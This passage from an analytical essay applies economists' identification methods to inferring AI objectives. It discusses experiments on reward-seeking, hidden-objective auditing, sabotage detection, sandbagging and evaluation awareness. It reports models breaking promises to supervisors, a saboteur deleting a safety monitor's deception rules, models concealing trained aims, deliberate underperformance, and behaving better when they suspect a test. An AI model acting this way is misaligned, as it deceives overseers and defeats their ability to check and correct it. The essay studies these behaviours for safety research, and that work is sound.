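A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers average over tasks in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a rate *p* already near 0 or 100% can hardly move.

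The documents work like an instrument because they are an outside change that shifts the model's beliefs about the grader. With only one authority, the exclusion restriction would require that the documents not change the model's beliefs about anyone else. Belief transfer violates that restriction, just as news of sick hens would violate the corresponding restriction in the egg market if it put shoppers off eggs.

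A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows why the contrast helps. Let *g* and *u* be the weights that the model puts on the grader's and the users' preferences, and suppose each preference raises the log-odds of the style it favours by its weight and lowers the log-odds of the other style by the same amount. The log-odds of a comprehension are then higher by *g* − *u* in the first copy and lower by *g* − *u* in the second, so the gap is 2(*g* − *u*). If a share *t* of each belief spills over to the other authority, the gap becomes

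2 × (1 − *t*) × (*g* − *u*)

The spillover shrinks the gap but does not change its sign, so the gap still shows which authority has more weight. It does not identify either weight separately, because adding the same amount to both would leave the gap unchanged.

The researchers could check the method against a known answer, as economists could with the sugar refiners' cost records. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap in the use of comprehensions between grader and users was 81 percentage points.

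The results for the user-pleasing version were less convincing, because its average gap on the other three sets of tasks slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the version's training, which had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader, and they point out that its gaps did move towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more trustworthy than the sign of any single gap.

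A further check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap in comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi did.

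### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers then took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the four is the model that OpenAI released. The researchers compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on coding style, which they expected to matter little. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

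On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, with estimated probabilities of practically 1. The gaps among the rivals changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98). The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

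Coding style is harmless, so they ran a second experiment on honesty. The model gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool, but it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

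| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, it made the promise and then broke it.

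The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task changed little. Nearly all of the 78 points came from telling the model that the grader rewards honesty. This is consistent with the model having already assumed that graders reward finished work. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because all of them made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies with each other, instead of with the original model, removes most of that effect because both had read about the same subjects.

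### Did the later model just remember the documents better?

The gap also depends on how strongly the documents influence the model while it works. If *m* measures that influence, the gap in the simple model becomes 2*m*(*g* − *u*). A later checkpoint that recalls the documents more readily will show a larger gap even if its weights *g* and *u* have not changed.

The pairs without the grader are a poor control for better recall. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes the model's preferences between the other authorities as near zero. Doubling *m* would leave a gap of zero unchanged, so better recall alone could widen the gaps in pairs with the grader while the pairs without it stayed flat. Economists have a related problem with weak instruments.

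Højmark and colleagues checked recall directly. Every checkpoint could answer questions about the documents accurately, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. On ten of the sets of tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents in 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, and the early one in about 1%. When the researchers kept only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of those ten sets, so the early gaps come from a small and unusual sample. Better recall probably explains part of the growth, as the researchers accept.

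The exclusion restriction is also in doubt. Training on the documents creates a new model, and the researchers did not compare it broadly with the original to see what else had changed. A model that has become a better programmer might also associate any claim about code with graders more than with company leaders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so. The evidence of growth also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Failing to find a gap in another model would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurement became reliable.

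### Objectives that please the grader for different reasons

Even a perfect version of the experiment could not distinguish between several objectives. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both do what earns the grader's approval when they believe it is observing them. The pricing algorithms had the same ambiguity, since a seller trying to avoid a price war looked like one that gave weight to its rival's profit.

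Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of such objectives. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or something else closely connected to being selected by training. Its goal might be a high reward on the current task, a high return on each individual action, or deployment by developers. A schemer also pursues selection, but only as a means to a further, often long-term goal.

Suppose a model can earn a reward of 6 by working honestly or 10 by cheating openly. If it cheats, its developers will withdraw it.

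| What the model wants | When pleasing the grader also keeps it in use | When cheating earns more but gets it withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | Pleases the grader | Cheats |
| To be the system in use | Pleases the grader | Works honestly |
| Influence for a long-term goal | Pleases the grader | Works honestly |

The belief experiment tests the middle column, where all three objectives predict the same behaviour. Redwood Research suggests testing the last column by honestly offering a model control over its own training in an isolated system and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This test works only if the model believes the offer, and even then it would not separate the last two objectives in the table.

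A model that pursues the return on each action is even closer to one that pursues reward on the whole task. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end, so every action in the task has the same return and the two objectives lead to the same choices. The choices could differ if developers scored individual steps by different standards. The difference might matter for safety, because it would be much harder for an AI system to seize power with a single action than over a whole task.

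### Recovering a reward from the change in a model

Another source of evidence is the difference between a model before and after training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use it to recover the reward that caused the change. They assume a common form of training, in which a reward model scores answers and a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, training maximises

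average of *R*(*x*,*y*) − κ × average of log[π₁(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)]

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, *R* is the reward and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

When training has reached the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from slightly more probability on an answer is *R*(*x*,*y*) − κ log[π₁(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] − κ, so this quantity has to be the same for every answer to the same prompt. Rearranging gives

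*R*(*x*,*y*) = κ log[π₁(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] + *C*(*x*)

where *C*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. The log ratio of the two policies therefore reveals how much better one answer scored than another.

For example, suppose a model gave a short answer to some question 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time before training, and gives each half the time afterwards. Training made the long answer 2.5 times as likely and the short one 0.625 times as likely. The log of 2.5/0.625 is 1.39, so the long answer received 1.39κ more reward than the short one. Someone who saw only the trained model might think it had no preference.

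Inferring a reward from policies resembles inferring marginal cost from prices in a merger simulation. Both use the condition for a maximum, and both are only as reliable as the assumption about what the agent was maximising and how. Comparing the trained model with the original adds something like a before-and-after merger study, because habits that training didn't change cancel out.

Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor can collect answers from both models but cannot see their probabilities. They therefore train a second network on line-ups, each with one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and ask it to pick out the trained model's answer. With rewards in units of κ, the probability that answer *i* is the right one is

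exp(*R*ᵢ) / [sum of exp(*R*ⱼ) over all answers *j* in the line-up]

The term *C*(*x*) is the same for every answer, so it cancels. In the example, if the line-up contained one long and one short answer, the long one would come from the trained model with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 0.625) = 80%. A network that learned to estimate such probabilities correctly would also have learned the difference in reward.

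They tested the method on five published reward models, so they knew the true rewards. Their headline correlation of 0.89 between recovered and true rewards is about the average across the five models, which ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. They write in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their results contradict this. Correlations between the rankings were a little lower, averaging 0.865, and the lowest was 0.81. The recovered reward put about 86% of pairs of answers in the right order.

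In a more practical test, the researchers trained the original model again on the recovered reward. GPT-4 then compared the new models with the ones whose rewards had been recovered, and preferred the new models 46 to 49% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it had no overall preference.

### What the recovered reward leaves open

Because *C*(*x*) is unknown, the method can compare answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. This is the mildest form of the reward-shaping ambiguity, since a whole answer is one decision with no later state to plan for. The auditor also needs to know κ to learn the size of the reward.

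The assumed form of training matters more. Without a penalty, a fully trained model would always give the highest-scoring answer and, like any optimal agent, would reveal much less about its reward. The log ratios would also fail to match the reward if training stopped early. The experiments tested the method under the kind of training it assumes, so the correlation of 0.89 is little evidence of the method's accuracy when that assumption is wrong.

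In the earlier example, training rewarded only correct answers, but flattery also became more common, so a simpler comparison would wrongly suggest that flattery was rewarded. The method avoids this mistake when the assumption holds. Correct answers became 1.33 times as likely whether or not they were flattering, so the log ratio assigns no separate reward to flattery.

Suppose training also changed the mix, so that three quarters of correct answers flattered the user instead of two thirds. Flattering correct answers would become 1.5 times as likely, while plain ones would stay as likely as before. The method would give flattery a reward of 0.41κ, although the developer had never rewarded it. This error might be useful to an auditor because it reveals a tendency that training strengthened by accident. But the recovered reward would then describe how the model's behaviour changed. It would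 differ from the true reward and might also differ from the model's objective.

The log ratio can't establish which objective a model has "internalized", which is what Beigi and colleagues say they aim to recover. If the helpful Agent A and the score-pursuing Agent B from the software-testing example had started from the same original model, the auditor would compute the same ratios for both on the training tasks, and so recover the same reward.

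They also break the recovered reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 features stood out, including ones for restating the same point and for adding needless caveats. These features come from the network that the researchers trained to imitate the reward, not from the language model itself. The researchers also needed answers already known to exploit the reward to find these features (they suggest 100 to 500), and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar problem would not have such answers.

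Joselowitz and colleagues recovered rewards from models trained to be less toxic and likewise used a recovered reward for new training. It often reduced toxicity at least as much as the original reward. A recovered reward that does better than the original must differ from it, so success in training is weak evidence that the method found the true reward. The researchers list non-identifiability among the main remaining problems, along with results that depend on the size of the model.

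Restricting the form of the reward in advance can make the result easier to interpret. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a model of polite speech from psychology. A speaker must comment on, say, a cake that deserves one star out of five, and chooses among phrases such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The probability of each phrase is proportional to

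exp(α × [*w*₁ × informativeness + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × self-presentation])

where self-presentation is the wish to appear honest or kind, the weights *w* describe the speaker's priorities, and α sets how closely choices follow them. This is much like estimating demand, where economists choose the features that buyers care about and let the data set the weights.

The researchers fitted these weights at several points during the training of eight models. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. On new data from commercial models, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, so they captured a real pattern in the choices. But the model of speech contains only three motives, so if a language model were pursuing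 approval from a grader that liked kind answers, the fitted weight on kindness would be high.

### Looking inside the model

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had planted in a model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit these biases, and then to hide this aim when asked about it.

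Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. Three could inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The result suggests that studying a model's behaviour from outside was not enough to identify an aim it had been trained to conceal, at least for this one team in the time it had. It does not establish how much access to the weights helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data, and a document about a reward model's bias toward chocolate is a strong clue. A fairer comparison would have given one team only the data and another only the weights.

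The researchers describe two techniques that worked. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the model's hidden aim that became active even when it answered innocent questions. The second, simpler technique was to have the model write the user's next message. Training had taught the model to conceal its aim when writing as the assistant, but the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it. This second technique tests the model's behaviour rather than reading its internal activity.

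That technique failed in a later replication. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The model also exploited biases that the researchers had held back from the later stages of its training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. After they trained it to resist questioning by an automated interrogator, it almost never revealed its aim, even when the interrogator already knew it or wrote the beginning of the model's replies. Having the model write the user's next message no longer worked either. In the original experiment, this method had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 11.4% for asking the model to complete a text about the assistant.

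Sheshadri and colleagues still found a clue in the model's internal activity. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a needless film recommendation or quoting a country's population. It also responded to the training documents about reward models. They found it with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that nobody had adapted to this model's training, which makes the result more encouraging for auditors.

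But they were in a much better position than an auditor would be, because they knew the objective and looked for features that were especially active on the data they had used to train it into the model. The feature they found also responded to chemistry terms and other technical writing, so an auditor who found it might have labelled it "chemistry" and not investigated further. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

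*AuditBench* (2026) allows larger comparisons by providing 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator that can use different tools, including some that read a model's internal activity. Researchers could isolate a tool's contribution by testing the same investigator with and without it. The first auditing game could not isolate the contribution of access to the weights in this way.

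### When behaviour is enough

Auditors can sometimes detect sabotage without seeing a model's internal activity. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to evade an audit. One version repaired a crashing safety monitor by deleting the monitor's rules for detecting deception. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from each of five models, and a human auditor who did not know which were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours.

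Without human help, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Average scores, like average egg prices, were not very informative because the important evidence was in particular events.

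These saboteurs concealed their objective less than the model in the first auditing game did. They sometimes wrote that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, which left little to infer. The audit therefore gives some assurance about overt saboteurs but little about a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone may be checking.

### How reliable internal evidence is

The UK's AI Security Institute tested ways to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. This problem is close to that of separating a model's ability from its objective. The institute tried to detect sandbagging from models' internal activity, using sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to detect a particular state from that activity. Both tools helped identify models that were sandbagging, but they were fragile and easily confused. Training the models on the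 tasks in question stopped sandbagging effectively but was less effective at detecting it. None of the methods was reliable enough to establish on its own whether a model was sandbagging.

Internal evidence can still reveal things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's published assessments of two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

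The Fable 5 result is stronger evidence than a correlation between a pattern and a behaviour, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the effect. Like the invented documents, the intervention is an instrument and needs a similar exclusion restriction. If suppressing the pattern also made the model worse at understanding its task, its reward would fall even if it had never been trying to please the grader.

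These tools are currently better at helping auditors decide where to look than at proving what objective a model is pursuing. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still needs to test whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the suspected objective would imply.

### Internal activity and cost records

Access to a model's internal activity, like access to a firm's cost records, reduces what an observer has to infer from behaviour. Genesove and Mullin used such records to calculate conduct in the sugar industry directly. But the refiners' records were in known units, such as pounds of raw sugar, whereas a feature in a language model comes without a label. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at what the model reads or writes when the feature is active, so the name depends partly on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

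Economists also had a formula for calculating conduct from cost records, but nobody has a formula for calculating how much weight a model puts on its grader's approval from the activity of a grader feature. A model might represent its grader in detail and still ignore it, just as a firm may know its rivals' costs without colluding with them.

In another respect, internal access could reveal more than cost records, which show what production costs but leave the economist to infer the firm's intentions. If researchers could read a model's internal activity reliably, they might see it choose an action because the grader would approve, which would be direct evidence of its objective. Such evidence would be more like the alleged agreements among the egg producers, which a price series could not have revealed.

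## When changing the test also changes the agent

In the software-testing example, with *a* at 140 and *b* at 2, the helpful Agent A writes 40 tests and the score-pursuing Agent B writes 30. If a system writes 30 tests, a developer can conclude that it is pursuing its score, but only by assuming that raising *b* does not change the system's ability or objective. This assumption is the exclusion restriction.

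After 30 tests, one more test is worth 80 to the user and normally takes Agent A 50 in effort. If unfamiliar software raises that effort to 80, Agent A stops at 30 tests and looks like Agent B. Repeating the experiment would give the same result.

The developer can also make the opposite mistake. With *b* at 2, Agent B scores 2,400 whether it writes 30 tests or 40, so its only loss from writing 40 is the effort of ten more tests, which is 200. If it suspects that the developer is looking for score-seekers, and it would lose more than 200 by being exposed, it will write 40 and look like Agent A.

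### Loss of ability

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways an agent can fail outside its training conditions. In a capability failure, the agent stops behaving sensibly. For example, an agent that has memorised one route through a grid gets stuck when it starts from a different square. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the training reward.

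They tried to tell these failures apart on a small grid by comparing how probable the agent's moves would be if it were heading for some square with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent that walked competently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had a probability of about 7%. The calculation needs a list of every goal the agent might have, so it soon becomes impractical in larger environments. It also would not help with the 30 tests, because it can detect a collapse of ability but not a modest decline, and Agent A still pursues a goal competently when its effort cost rises.

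Failures of ability and of goal can also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent has to know whether it can reach a target to judge whether the target is worth pursuing. An agent that wants a coin but wrongly believes the coin is out of reach will walk past it.

### Learning the wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

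Moving the coin separated two goals that had earned the same reward in training, "get the coin" and "go right", much as raising *b* separates Agents A and B. But this experiment also needs an exclusion restriction. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, and such an agent could run past it while still wanting coins. The agents collected the coin more often than an agent that ignored it would have by accident, so they had not learned to ignore it entirely.

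A third explanation was that the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these were not noticeably different when a coin was present. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

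More recent work suggests that goals learned in this way are fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some agents had one target, and others were given a second in a later stage of training. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The researchers scored every object for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs they had left out of the scoring. For about 90% of these pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

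This design separates goals from abilities well, because both objects are in the same maze and the agent needs the same skills to reach either. The results are encouraging for inferring an objective from behaviour, but they also show that knowing the latest training reward is not enough to identify it. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two stages could change their final preferences considerably. Language models also go through several stages of training.

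It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn to value. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more there.

### Suspecting a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

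A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Agent B gives up 200 by writing 40 tests instead of 30. If it would lose 1,000 by being exposed, pretending is worthwhile only when it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above 20%. At 10%, it would consider the possibility and write 30 tests anyway. Agent A might consider it just as often and write the 40 tests it would have written anyway. A figure of 96% is therefore compatible with suspicion changing nearly everything the model did or nothing at all.

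To find out, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of the effect. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from the audited model's internal activity that the audited model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. This figure is closer to measuring an effect than AISI's, but it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The two percentages come from different tests, so they can't be combined to estimate how often suspicion makes a difference.

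OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research that comes closer to the necessary comparison. The researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove or add thoughts about evaluation. The model took covert actions, meaning it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, more often when they removed these thoughts and less often when they added them. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the added text might also have reminded the model of rules it was supposed to follow.

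This result makes another finding in the same work harder to interpret. Training against covert actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. The training also made models more aware of being tested, so some of the fall may be due to that awareness rather than a change in objective. On conversations resembling ordinary use, the training only cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but we would expect a smaller reduction if awareness had exaggerated the first.

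Other studies differ on how much awareness of being tested matters. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite one in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most a small effect on open models' answers. In another, the effect varied in size and direction between models. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every test result.

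Evaluators also cannot rely on models to mention that they suspect a test. When AISI asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards also has a drawback, because the question may give the model an idea it did not have while working.

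Donnelly and colleagues looked inside a model for signs of unspoken awareness that it was being tested. They trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Without further instructions, it added the sign to 91% of answers on a standard exam benchmark but to none on a set of harmful requests, so it seemed to rely on how much a question resembled an exam. The researchers then tried three families of tools for reading the model's internal activity, without giving them any information about the sign's meaning. None consistently did better than chance at predicting when the sign would appear, although the researchers considered this an easy case.

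A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was taking. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model's objective may partly cause it to form convenient beliefs.

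XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. More tests that the models recognise as tests would not settle this, because the models would behave well in them under either explanation.

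### Inability and unwillingness

A low score is also ambiguous, since a model may be unable to do a task or may be holding back. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which the answer is known. They taught a small language model two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. As "Alice" it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A.

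Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The underlying questions were the same, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them, but training had made it respond as Alice. An observer who saw only the B questions might have thought the model couldn't answer them. The researchers taught the model to refuse, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

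In a variant of the experiment, the unhelpful persona answered with the letter after the correct one. A model that followed this rule exactly would score zero on four-option questions, while one that guessed would score about 25%. A score near zero would therefore suggest that the model knew the answers. But a model that held back more carefully could score about as well as a weaker one.

Training a model further can provide additional evidence. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

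Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. But it sometimes improved honest models too, perhaps because the example clarified what sort of answer the task required. To illustrate what this means for an observer, suppose one model in ten is holding back, and training raises the scores of 95% of these models and 30% of honest ones.

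| After training | Models holding back, per 1,000 tested | Honest models, per 1,000 tested | Chance that a model was holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| Score does not rise | 5 | 630 | under 1% |

An unchanged score after training is strong evidence that the model was unable to do the task, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it was unwilling. One example can hardly teach a model advanced mathematics, so a large jump after one example suggests the model already had the ability. The same jump after thousands of examples may reflect learning.

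The 95% in this calculation may be too high. Taylor and colleagues used models that held back unless the prompt contained a password, and they warn that models with goals of their own might be harder to restore to full performance. Training on examples from other tasks did not work even on the password models, so evaluators would need correct examples of the task they are worried about.

### Varying and randomising the test

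One response to all these difficulties is to make many small changes instead of one large one. The table gives the number of tests each agent writes when *a* is 140. The last column is for a version of Agent A that works normally until *b* exceeds 1.5, after which the work becomes much harder for it.

| *b* | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, struggling above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
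| 1.25 | 53 | 48 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

At *b* = 2 the struggling agent looks just like Agent B, but the two differ at intermediate values. Small changes are also less likely to make the task seem strange or arouse suspicion.

This does not work if ability declines in step with increases in *b*. Suppose Agent A's effort cost is 20*q* + *bq*²/2, so that useful tests become harder to find at the same rate as their value falls. Agent A then writes (*a* − 20)/(2*b*) tests, which is also Agent B's formula, so no variation in *a* and *b* could distinguish the two agents. Software with fewer faults could easily make useful tests harder to find and also make their value fall faster.

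Testers can also vary only the features they think of. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model and gave it tasks dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on the 2025 tasks improved its performance on them, but it still underperformed on the 2026 and 2027 tasks. Adding the 2026 tasks to the training did not help with the 2027 ones. A developer can test a model only on imitations of conditions that don't exist yet.

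Varying the training environment can prevent the ambiguity from arising, but how much variation is enough depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it elsewhere. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to seek it anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

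Developers can also choose the variations deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours training situations in which the agent's regret is high. An agent that always runs right has high regret on a level where the coin is on the left, so training would concentrate on such levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward works less well, because some levels offer little reward to any agent and so don't help identify the agent's goal. Auditors could similarly choose the tests on which the suspected objectives predict the most different behaviour.

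Randomly assigning values of *b* to tasks ensures that tasks with a high *b* are not, on average, harder for unrelated reasons, such as coming from messier projects. It doesn't stop a high *b* from making a task seem strange. Mixing the experimental tasks with ordinary work can make them harder to recognise. If a model is equally suspicious at every value of *b*, and suspicion always adds the same number of tests, the comparison between values is unaffected. But if suspicion leads Agent B to imitate Agent A at every value, the comparison will give a precise but wrong result.

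A developer can check the exclusion restriction more directly by measuring the system's ability separately. The developer could ask the system to write exactly 40 tests for the unfamiliar software, then record the time and computation it uses. If the fortieth test takes no more work than it would on familiar software, lack of ability is a poor explanation for stopping at 30. This assumes that the system does not make the work look harder than it is, so the measurement is most useful when the system has no apparent reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

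### Bounds when the restriction is only roughly true

Economists who doubt an exclusion restriction can ask how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. In the egg example, sales fell by 10 million dozen. If news of sick hens explains between 0 and 4 million dozen of that drop, the higher price explains the remaining 6 to 10 million. The economist gets a range instead of a single estimate, but no longer needs to claim that the news had no effect.

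The same reasoning works for the software tests. Let *w* be the weight an agent puts on its score, from 0 for Agent A to 1 for Agent B, with effort costs such that all these agents behave identically while *b* is 1. Suppose that raising *b* to 2 also adds an amount δ to the effort cost of every test. With *a* at 140, the agent writes

*q* = (120 − δ)/(3 + *w*)

If the developer observes 30 tests, then *w* = 1 − δ/30. If δ is exactly zero, the weight is 1. If δ can be anything up to 10, the weight is between two thirds and 1, so the system still puts considerable weight on its score. The purely helpful agent becomes possible only when δ reaches 30, which would raise its effort cost at that point from 50 to 80. The developer therefore needs to judge only whether so large an increase is believable, which doesn't require knowing δ. The separate measures of ability can help with that judgment.

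Bounds for evaluation awareness can be much wider. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and suspects a test in 96% of them. If the developer assumes nothing about how suspicion affects behavior, the misbehavior rate without suspicion could be anything from zero to 97%, because the model might have misbehaved in every run where it suspected a test and behaved well. If suspicion changed the outcome in at most 5% of runs, the rate would be at most 6%. This bound depends almost entirely on the 5% limit, which can't be estimated just by counting how often the model mentions a test. Experiments that edit the model's reasoning, as OpenAI's did, are one way to estimate it.

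*Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Such a warning would be more useful if it included how much more common the awareness, or how much stronger the capabilities, would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Firms that know someone is watching

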